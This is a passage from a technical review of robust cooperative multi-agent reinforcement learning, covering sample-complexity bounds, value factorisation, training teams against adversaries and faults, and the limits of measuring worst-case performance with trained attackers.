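Each batch contains next states from only one joint action, so the method never pools samples from different joint actions before taking the worst case. One batch serves every agent, however many there are. After the last round, the agents' average payoffs become the future values for the previous time step. To issue a recommendation, a coordinator secretly picks a round at random and draws each agent's action from that agent's strategy for that round. The coordinator therefore needs to store only each agent's strategy for each round,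 not a table of joint actions.

The worst case computed from a batch is still slightly off on average. If a joint action leads to each of the two states in the example half the time, its true worst case is 0, but the average estimate is 0.25 from a batch of one next state, 0.094 from a batch of four, and 0.020 from a batch of 100. Wang proved that the average error is at most the range of future values divided by $2\sqrt n$. This bound does not depend on the number of states, because for any threshold the calculation uses only the share of next states in the batch whose value exceeds it, and the number of states does not affect how accurately a batch estimates that share.

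Write $A_*$ for the largest number of actions that any single agent has. Wang's bound is

$$\frac{S\,A_*\,H^5D^4}{\varepsilon^4}.$$

The number of samples grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$ because the number of rounds and the batch size each grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$. Halving the error therefore takes sixteen times as many samples, compared with four times for the method that estimates every joint action.

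### Which method needs fewer samples

This example has ten agents with five actions each, ten time steps, a radius of 0.5 and an error of 0.1. For contamination sets, $R$ is also 0.5. Without constants and logarithmic factors, the bounds give the following numbers of samples for each state.

| Source | Uncertainty set | Equilibrium | Samples per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Ball around each joint action | Nash, correlated or coarse correlated | 2.0 trillion |
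| Shi and co-authors, later paper | Ball around the average over the others' actions | Coarse correlated | 1.0 trillion |
| Wang | Ball around each joint action | Coarse correlated | 80 billion |
| Jiao and Li | Contamination | Coarse correlated | 10 million |

For the standard set, Wang's bound is smaller than that of Shi and colleagues when

$$\frac{\prod_i A_i}{A_*}>\frac{H^2D^3}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

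In this case the left side is 1,953,125 and the right side is 80,000, so the new bound is about 24 times smaller. The right side grows quickly as the radius or the error tolerance shrinks.

| Radius | Error | Right side | Agents needed before Wang's bound is smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 80,000 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 8 million | 11 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 million | 12 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 billion | 14 |

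A radius of 0.5 lets the adversary redirect half of the probability at every step, which is far more error than most designers would expect. The rows with a radius of 0.1 are more realistic, and in those rows the advantage appears only with twelve or more agents.

These bounds are useful for comparing how the methods scale, but they do not predict how much data a project would need. With Wang's stated constants, 100 states and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about three billion rounds of 160,000 samples each for every state and early time step of the example. These settings are impractical. Smaller ones may work well, but the theorem does not cover them.

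Part of the saving in samples also comes from seeking only an equilibrium, which may be worse than the team's best policy. Suppose that ten robots with a shared reward can reach a good state only through one of their 9,765,625 joint actions. If they use a joint action that differs from the good one for two or more robots, no robot can correct it alone, so the team is already in equilibrium and the learner may stop. Without other information, any method would need millions of samples to find the good joint action. A cooperative team that wants its highest robust value therefore cannot rely on the small sample counts for equilibria.

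### Learning from play

Outside a simulator, agents cannot ask what would happen in an arbitrary state. *Online Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Model Uncertainties* (2025) studies agents that learn only from the episodes they play. The measure is regret, here the total shortfall from equilibrium over $T$ episodes. According to Gai and Shi's survey of bounds, it grows at most as

$$\sqrt{D\,H\,S\,\textstyle\prod_i A_i\;T}.$$

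The average shortfall per episode thus falls as $1/\sqrt T$, but the number of episodes needed to reach a given average is again proportional to the number of joint actions. Wang points out that some growth of this kind is unavoidable for Nash equilibria, but nobody has shown that it is unavoidable for coarse correlated equilibria.

Total variation balls also make it harder for agents to learn from play, because the adversary may send a robot into an aisle that it never enters under the nominal model. The robot's robust value depends on what that aisle is like, but the robot has no experience of it. Wang cites a proof that, even for a single agent, no method can learn efficiently in this setting without further assumptions. It is enough to assume that the lowest possible future value is zero, because the agent then knows how bad the adversary's worst state is without visiting it.

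The two-player method of He and Parker also learns from episodes, with a central learner that controls both players during training. The learner builds an uncertainty set around the observed frequencies, shrinks it as data accumulate, and steers play towards combinations of states and actions that it has rarely seen. It returns either an approximate equilibrium of the true game or a certificate that no exact equilibrium in stationary policies exists. The number of episodes needed grows with the number of joint actions and with the inverse of the probability of reaching the least accessible combination. The uncertainty set describes what the learner does not yet know, so it offers no lasting protection if the environment changes after training.

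Gai and Shi instead address the unvisited aisle by having agents play in an altered environment that imitates the current worst case, so the episodes include the states to which the adversary would send them. The designer must be able to alter the environment, which in practice requires a simulator.

### Too many states for a table

All the bounds for tables grow with the number of states, and ten robots on 100 cells have $10^{20}$ joint states. Gai and Shi replace the table with linear functions. Each agent describes its own state-action pairs by $d$ numerical features. Its expected reward and next-state probabilities, averaged over the other agents' actions, must be linear in those features whatever policies the others follow. Only the nominal model has to satisfy this condition, and the adversary may choose models that do not. With a generative model and the policy-dependent uncertainty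 set, the method finds a robust coarse correlated equilibrium from about

$$\frac{H^9d^3}{\varepsilon^4}$$

samples in total, regardless of the number of states. When the agents learn by playing in the altered environment, their regret grows as $d\,A_*H^2\sqrt T$.

With ten steps, fifty features and an error of 0.1, the first formula gives about $10^{18}$ samples. In the ten-agent example, Wang's bound for a table reaches the same total at about 16 million states, so the linear method doesn't save samples in smaller games. For the robots on the grid, the linear method needs far fewer samples, provided that fifty features describe how each robot's surroundings respond to it. If the designer has no better features than one for each combination of state and action, $d$ is proportional to the number of states, and the total grows with the cube of the number of states.

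## Training neural-network teams against adversaries

Linear features help only if the designer can find good ones. Otherwise, engineers train neural networks, which learn their own features from raw inputs such as positions and sensor readings. A network's size does not depend on the number of joint states, so it can handle the $10^{20}$ joint states of ten robots on a grid. However, most of the guarantees from the earlier sections no longer hold, so the designer has to judge these methods mainly by experiment.

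### Central training and separate execution

A network that scored every joint action of ten robots with five moves each would need nearly ten million outputs. Most researchers avoid this with centralised training and decentralised execution. The learning algorithm uses the full joint state and every agent's actions in the simulator, but the network each robot runs in the field takes only that robot's own past observations and actions as input.

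Value factorisation is one way to train such networks. Robot $i$'s network assigns a score $Q_i(h_i,a_i)$ to each move $a_i$ the robot can make, where $h_i$ is the robot's history. A mixing rule combines the scores of the chosen moves into an estimate of the team's value, and training adjusts the networks until that estimate fits the rewards. The ten robots need only fifty scores per step. The method works if the moves with the highest individual scores together form a best joint action, a condition called individual-global-max. Three designs aim to meet this condition.

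- VDN adds the scores.
- QMIX feeds them into a mixing network whose output never falls when one robot's score rises. The joint state can change how much each score counts.
- QTRAN learns the team's value separately. It trains the sum of the scores to match that value at the joint action the scores recommend, and not to fall below it elsewhere, up to a correction that is the same for all joint actions.

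VDN and QMIX cannot represent every task. Suppose two robots earn 1 if they cross the same bridge and 0 if they split up. VDN fails because no sum of separate scores for the robots gives 1 for both matching choices and 0 for both mismatches. QMIX also fails, because each robot's better move depends on its partner's.

MADDPG and MAPPO, two other standard algorithms, give each robot a policy network instead. During training, a separate network called a critic estimates values from the full information. The robots do not need the critic after training.

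### The first adversarial methods

Pinto and colleagues (2017) brought the zero-sum game to neural-network controllers with robust adversarial reinforcement learning. Their method uses the alternating scheme described in the section on linear systems. One network, the protagonist, controls a simulated robot, and another applies disturbing forces to it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* that the method assumes the worst disturbance is always useful to learn from. It also has only one protagonist, so it does not address coordination within a team.

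M3DDPG (2019) extended MADDPG to uncertain teammates. Each agent learns as if all the others shifted their actions slightly in the directions that hurt it most. In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) object that this treats every teammate as an adversary, although an attacker or a fault is unlikely to affect all of them.

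### When every agent assumes its own worst case

Qu, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization*, show that agents can also fail to coordinate when each agent separately plans for the worst case. In one example, two agents each choose A or B, and one of two models of the environment is true. In each model, the team's value is the sum of two scores.

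| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's score for A | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Agent 1's score for B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Agent 2's score for A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Agent 2's score for B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

If each agent maximises its own worst case, agent 1 plays B and agent 2 plays A.

| Joint action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Team's worst case | Sum of separate worst cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
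| A, A | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| A, B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B, A | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B, B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The pair B, A guarantees only 0.6, although the team could have guaranteed 0.7 by matching. The separate calculations undervalue the matching pairs because they combine agent 1's score from one model with agent 2's score from the other, and only one model can be true.

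Qu and colleagues address this by using a single adversary for the whole team. They define every agent's scores under one shared model, the one that is worst for the team's best robust joint action. This works if the uncertainty set is rectangular by history and joint action, as they assume, because the set then contains a model that combines all the worst cases. The example has no such model, since model 1 is worst for A, B and model 2 is worst for B, A. Under model 1 alone the agents would choose B, A, and under model 2 alone they would choose A, B, which guarantees just 0.4.

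The mixing rule must also be able to represent the robust values, which in the example are 0.7, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. No sum of the agents' separate scores can match all four. The closest sum, with the four joint actions weighted equally, gives 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6, so a VDN team trained this way would again choose B, A. QMIX cannot represent the values either, but QTRAN can.

### Robust value factorisation in buildings and StarCraft

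The change to the training code is small. For a contamination set of size $\rho$, Qu and colleagues assume that the worst next state has a value of zero, so they only have to lower the discount factor to $\gamma(1-\rho)$, as in the load-carrying example. For a total variation ball, an extra network learns the threshold below which next states count as bad.

The experiments tested the method on simulated heating, ventilation and air conditioning. Each algorithm trained in one climate and season and was then tested in a different climate and season. The table gives normalised returns, averaged over five training runs.

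| Training | VDN | QMIX | QTRAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Robust, total variation | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Robust, contamination | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| GroupDR, an earlier robust method | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.52 |

Robust training with total variation did best in every column, but the evidence is uneven. The standard errors are mostly around 0.05, so the gain for QMIX could be chance, and the VDN version only ties with GroupDR, which trains on several environments and optimizes for the worst of them. When only the season changed, the gains over ordinary training were between 0.02 and 0.05. Qu and colleagues also chose the radius by testing on two other climates, so they tuned the robust methods with some information about changed conditions.

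Their other test used StarCraft II, a strategy game in which each agent controls one soldier. They added noise to the agents' readings of enemy positions. The robust versions of VDN and QMIX won more often than the ordinary ones at small values of $\rho$, but this advantage shrank and then reversed as $\rho$ grew. The reversal is direct evidence of over-caution. The results are weaker evidence that an adversary helps, because the contamination method is the same as ordinary training with a lower discount factor, so a designer could get the same policy by tuning that factor alone.

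### Does a worst-case opponent make the team timid?

In a foraging task where food items are too heavy for one robot, a team trained against constant sabotage may never learn to lift them, because a robot that expects its partner to fail will not walk to one. The team may also learn the wrong skills, since real faults are rarely the most damaging ones possible. A team that has learned to outmanoeuvre a saboteur may be no better at working around a jammed wheel.

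In *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, Kazari and Dán (2026) report results relevant to both complaints. They trained ordinary MAPPO teams and several kinds of robust team, then let an adversary take over one member. Their tasks included a five-agent foraging game and Spread, in which three agents have to position themselves around an area. None of the teams met the stealthy attack in the table during training. This attack does less damage so that the adversary's behaviour looks more normal. Scores run from 0 to 1.

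| Training | Foraging, no attack | Foraging, stealthy attack | Spread, no attack | Spread, stealthy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MAPPO | 0.97 | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| EIR-MAPPO | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Gen-Maxmin | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| RAP | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| BATPAL | 1.00 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.72 |

EIR-MAPPO, Gen-Maxmin and RAP are earlier methods that train against different kinds of worst-case adversaries. In foraging, all three lost substantial performance when there was no attack, while BATPAL, Kazari and Dán's method, lost none. Against the stealthy attack, EIR-MAPPO and RAP did worse than teams with no robust training in both tasks.

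Robust training does not always reduce performance when there is no attack. In their two StarCraft tasks, all the methods won at least 94% of games without an attack. Qu and colleagues also found that robust training sometimes improved returns in the training environment, which they attribute to fewer errors from partial observation and separate execution. Over-caution therefore depends on the task and on how the designer limits the adversary, and researchers have tried several kinds of limit.

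### Making faults expensive

*Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents MARTA, a method that penalizes an adversary for each fault it causes, so that it saves faults for the moments when they matter. During training, an extra network called the Switcher observes the team and, at every step, either does nothing or makes one agent malfunction. Each malfunction carries a penalty $c$ for the Switcher. The faulty agent then acts at random or follows a policy trained to do as much damage as possible.

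Suppose a robot that freezes in an open aisle lowers the team's return by 0.2, and one that freezes at a junction lowers it by 5. With a penalty of 1 for each fault, the Switcher causes faults only at junctions. Without a penalty, it causes a fault at every step, and the method becomes ordinary worst-case training. A designer who cannot choose a sensible penalty can instead allow a fixed number of faults and add the number remaining to the state, as in the "lightning does not strike twice" model.

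In a traffic game, the trained Switcher concentrated its faults at intersections and at the points where cars enter and leave. With faults injected during the test, adding MARTA to QMIX raised the final return by 11% in that game, 21% in a pursuit game and 45% in foraging. In StarCraft it raised the return by 115% with three soldiers and 9% with eight. Losing one soldier weakens a team of three much more than a team of eight, so the small team had more to gain. The timing of faults also mattered, as a version that caused them at random moments did much worse in the pursuit game than the learned Switcher.

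Mguni and colleagues trained each system only three times and reported its best saved version, so the gains of around 10% are uncertain. Their proof that learning converges covers learning with tables and linear functions, not the neural networks used in the experiments.

Another way to restrain the adversary is to discourage it from attacking a robot that is already in trouble. Wu and colleagues found that standard adversarial training left a simulated walking robot near the ground and barely moving for much of its practice, so it saw little good walking to learn from. Their method, RACER, gives the adversary the reward

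$$r_{\text{adv}}=-\big(r_{\text{robot}}+R(s)\big),$$

where $R(s)$ is large in dangerous states, such as when the torso is low. Knocking over a stumbling robot still lowers $r_{\text{robot}}$, but it now raises $R(s)$ as well, so the adversary gains less from it. RACER also corrects a flaw in the value estimates. Its learning algorithm keeps two estimates and uses the lower one, and adversarial training drives them apart. If they read 10 and 4, the robot learns from the 4 and becomes too pessimistic. RACER adds a penalty for large disagreements.

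Wu and colleagues tested RACER on four simulated single robots, with five training runs each. After training they froze the robot's policy and trained a new adversary against it.

| Method | Walker | Hopper | Cheetah | Cart and pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust adversarial reinforcement learning | 258 ± 50 | 153 ± 112 | 268 ± 52 | 498 ± 1 |
| Adversary with gradually rising rationality | 254 ± 47 | 145 ± 196 | 293 ± 42 | 498 ± 1 |
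| RACER | 300 ± 47 | 190 ± 191 | 310 ± 27 | 499 ± 0.3 |

(The figures after ± are standard deviations, and the method in the middle row is that of Reddi and colleagues.)

RACER has the highest average on every task, but the differences are smaller than the spread between runs, except perhaps on the walker task. The results suggest that the correction helps but don't prove it, and nobody has yet shown that it helps a team.

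### Beliefs about who is faulty

A team can also keep its normal habits until it has evidence that something is wrong. Suppose a robot that relies on its partner earns 10 if the partner is sound and 0 if the partner is faulty, while a robot that works alone earns 4. One partner in ten is faulty. Before the robot decides, 80% of faulty partners and 5% of sound ones behave oddly. After odd behaviour, the probability of a fault rises from 10% to 64%, so relying on the partner earns 3.6 on average, less than working alone.

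| Policy | Partner sound | Partner faulty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rely on the partner | 10 | 0 | 9.0 |
| Always work alone | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Work alone after odd behaviour | 9.7 | 3.2 | 9.05 |

The last policy keeps almost all of the ordinary performance and most of the protection.

Li, Guo and colleagues turned this idea into EIR-MAPPO. At the start of each training episode, the algorithm randomly chooses whether an adversary controls an agent and, if so, which one. Each agent has a belief network that uses the agent's history to estimate which teammate is the adversary, and the agent's policy uses that estimate. The belief networks can learn from the adversary's true identity, which is available in the simulator. The adversary learns faster than the team, for the same reason that unequal step sizes helped in the warehouse game.

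Experiments compared EIR-MAPPO with six other methods, including a version without beliefs and an ideal version that knew the true adversary, on a small matrix game, foraging, and a StarCraft battle of four soldiers against three. Each member of every trained team was attacked in turn. EIR-MAPPO did about as well as the ideal version and matched ordinary MAPPO when there was no attack. Averaged over learned, random, observation-based and transferred attacks, it beat the other methods by 5.8% in the matrix game, 5.9% in foraging and 25.5% in StarCraft. In one battle, an adversary walked towards the enemy, and two wounded soldiers in the team without beliefs fell back as if a comrade were covering them, which left another wounded soldier exposed.

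EIR-MAPPO assumes that the same agent stays faulty for the whole episode. In tests by Mguni and colleagues, it performed about as well as MARTA when this was true. When any agent could fail at any step, MARTA did better in all four environments.

It also assumes that the adversary wants to do as much damage as possible. Kazari and Dán drop that assumption. They grade attacks by how much they would hurt an ordinary, unprotected team:

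$$\eta=\frac{V_{\max}-V_{\text{attack}}}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the team's value with no attack and $V_{\min}$ its value under the worst attack on that agent. If these are 1.0 and 0.2, an attack that leaves the team with 0.6 has severity 0.5. They divide severity into four classes. In each class, an adversary learns to hurt the current team as much as it can, provided that its effect on the ordinary team stays within the class. The agents train against all four and learn to recognise which one they face.

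The classes make the adversaries more varied, because an attack that does little harm to the ordinary team has to behave differently from one that does severe harm. Kazari and Dán prove a lower bound on this difference. They also prove that mild attacks can do only limited harm. If the states are visible, a team that plays the safest policy for the mildest of four classes falls short of the best possible reply by at most a quarter of $V_{\max}-V_{\min}$.

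In a StarCraft battle with a team of five agents, BATPAL won 72% of games against a newly trained attack it had not faced before, 98% without an attack, and 52% against a less conspicuous attack. Without the belief network, it won 33%, 96% and 30%, respectively. A version given the true severity class also won only 34% against the new attack. Kazari and Dán argue that the class indicates how damaging an attack is but not what the attacker does, so a team that relies on it adapts less well to unfamiliar behaviour.

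### Populations of adversaries

Variety can also come from training against several adversaries at once. RAP, one of Kazari and Dán's comparison methods, does this and was the least reliable in the Spread game. They also tried training BATPAL's team against four fixed adversaries with different degrees of stealth. In the five-agent StarCraft battle, this team won 42% of the time against the new attack and 14% against the less conspicuous one, compared with 72% and 52% for the full method.

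*Learning to Contest* (2026) suggests that whether the training adversaries learn matters more than how many there are. It trains cooperative agents against a free-rider and measures the free-rider's advantage as a ratio, where 1 means no advantage. The cooperators trained against one learning adversary, four learning adversaries at once, or a league that included the adversary's earlier versions. All three methods brought the ratio to between about 1.2 and 1.5, with no clear difference over five runs. Training against a static adversary left it between 1.8 and 2.2. The agents have separate interests rather than a shared team reward, so the comparison is only suggestive for robust control. The result is consistent with the failure of the four fixed adversaries.

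### Robustness without an adversary

A team of $N$ agents has $2^N-1$ possible sets of faulty members, over a thousand for ten robots. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) argues that no adversary can train properly for all of them, and drops the adversary altogether. The method, MIR3, trains the team in normal conditions and subtracts from its reward

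$$\lambda\, I(h;a),$$

where $I(h;a)$, the mutual information, measures how much an agent's history reveals about its action. An agent that always copies its neighbour's last move has high mutual information, and a faulty neighbour can lead it anywhere. An agent that goes to the meeting point whatever the others do has none. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, the penalised reward is a lower bound on an objective that combines normal performance and performance under attack.

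In a StarCraft test, small values of the penalty $\lambda$ made the team more robust and slightly better at ordinary play. Above 0.0005, the agents ignored so much of their history that both robustness and ordinary play collapsed.

The tests compared MIR3 with M3DDPG and other methods that train against adversaries, on six StarCraft tasks with MADDPG or QMIX as the base algorithm. After each team was trained and frozen, a new adversary learned to control one of its members. MIR3 performed better against these new adversaries than all of the other methods in all six tasks. In a simulated rendezvous task with ten robots, MIR3 took 0.63 seconds per training epoch, compared with 0.61 for ordinary MADDPG and 1.57 to 2.82 for the adversarial methods.

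The rendezvous policies then ran unchanged on ten real e-puck2 robots, which are small and wheeled, in an arena two metres square. One robot acted as the adversary while the others tried to gather. The MADDPG robots failed to gather. Under the adversarial methods, one or more robots followed the adversary away from the group. The MIR3 robots stayed together, and their average reward was 14.29% higher than that of the best competing method. This is one of the few tests of robust team learning on physical hardware, but it covers a single simple task in which ignoring a misbehaving neighbour is nearly always right. Tasks that need close cooperation, such as two robots carrying a crate, would be a harder test of the penalty. The paper acknowledges that training against an explicit adversary may work better when only one or a few kinds of fault can occur.

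### Do gains transfer, and how much is tuning?

A robust policy is more useful if it also copes with disturbances its designer did not anticipate. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran 82,620 relevant experiments. They trained teams with MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO on 18 tasks involving robot hands, drones, traffic lights and power grids, changing one training setting at a time. They then tested each team against 13 disturbances to observations, actions or the environment, some affecting all agents slightly and others affecting a single agent strongly. They also measured resilience, the ability to recover once the disturbance has ended.

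The teams that performed best in normal conditions were also the most robust to mild disturbances, so a designer who expects only small errors can train for performance alone. This link weakened steadily as disturbances became more severe. Teams that withstood altered actions did not reliably withstand false observations or a changed environment. Teams that coped with a slight disturbance to every member also did not reliably cope with a strong disturbance to one member, although the evidence for this is weaker, while still statistically significant.

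These comparisons used teams trained without an adversary, so they do not directly show whether training against one kind of disturbance protects against others. The evidence on that is mixed. Li, Guo and colleagues reported that EIR-MAPPO, trained only against altered actions, also resisted false observations, while a method trained against false observations failed against altered actions. They reason that a false observation does harm only by changing what an agent does. But Li, Mao and colleagues cite EIR-MAPPO as an example of robustness that failed to transfer to false observations. Until this is resolved, a designer should test each kind of disturbance separately, on both single agents and the whole team.

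Tuning mattered at least as much as the choice of method. In half of the 18 tasks, training settings affected the results more than the algorithm did. Choosing the best settings for each task raised normal performance by 53% on average, robustness by 35% and resilience by 60%. The same settings improved ERNIE, a method designed for robustness, by 89%, 66% and 83% respectively. Helpful changes included letting the critic learn faster than the policy and keeping the best saved version of a team instead of the last. Some standard practices made results worse, such as having all agents share one network, which lowered robustness in the power grid and traffic tasks, where agents at different points need different strategies.

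These averages are probably somewhat too high, because Li, Mao and colleagues chose the settings using the same measures they reported. Even so, the effect is large enough to make small differences between published methods hard to interpret. For example, EIR-MAPPO's inventors found that it matched MAPPO in foraging without an attack, while Kazari and Dán, using a different foraging map and their own training runs, measured 0.59 for EIR-MAPPO and 0.97 for MAPPO.

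### Why the measured worst case is too optimistic

All of these robustness scores come from adversaries that somebody trained. Let $V(\pi,\sigma)$ be the return of a team policy $\pi$ against an adversary policy $\sigma$. For any trained adversary $\hat\sigma$,

$$V(\pi,\hat\sigma)\;\ge\;\min_{\sigma}V(\pi,\sigma).$$

The right-hand side is the team's true guarantee, so a test against one adversary can overstate it but never understate it. If the warehouse robots go north 90% of the time, their success rate is 0.42 against an adversary that has learned to guard the north corridor 60% of the time, but only 0.10 against one that always guards it.

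The designer can compute the adversary's worst reply exactly when policies are stored in small tables, but a neural-network adversary has to find its reply by gradient learning and can get stuck in the same ways as the team. The adversary from training is an especially poor test, since the team has already adapted to it. Kazari and Dán tested each team in the five-agent StarCraft battle against ten attacks, including those trained against the competing methods, and the win rates show how large the error can be.

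| Team | Against its own training adversary | Lowest of the ten attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gen-Maxmin | 64% | 0% |
| RAP | 58% | 8% |
| EIR-MAPPO | 20% | 7% |
| BATPAL | 55% (hardest of its four) | 38% |

Gen-Maxmin won nearly two-thirds of its games against its own adversary but lost every game against another attack, so testing it only against that adversary would have overstated its robustness. The gap was smaller in the ten-agent battle, where Gen-Maxmin's win rate fell from 92% to 49% and RAP's from 84% to 74%.

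Better tests narrow the gap, usually by freezing the team and training a new adversary against it, as Wu and colleagues and the MIR3 researchers did. This is preferably repeated from several starting points. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026), which trains single agents against altered inputs, evaluates each policy against a large population of adversarial configurations. Even the lowest score from many attacks is only an upper limit on the team's guaranteed performance, and adding stronger attacks can only lower it. Stronger attacks can also change how methods rank, since a method may score well merely because gradient-based adversaries have trouble learning against its policies.
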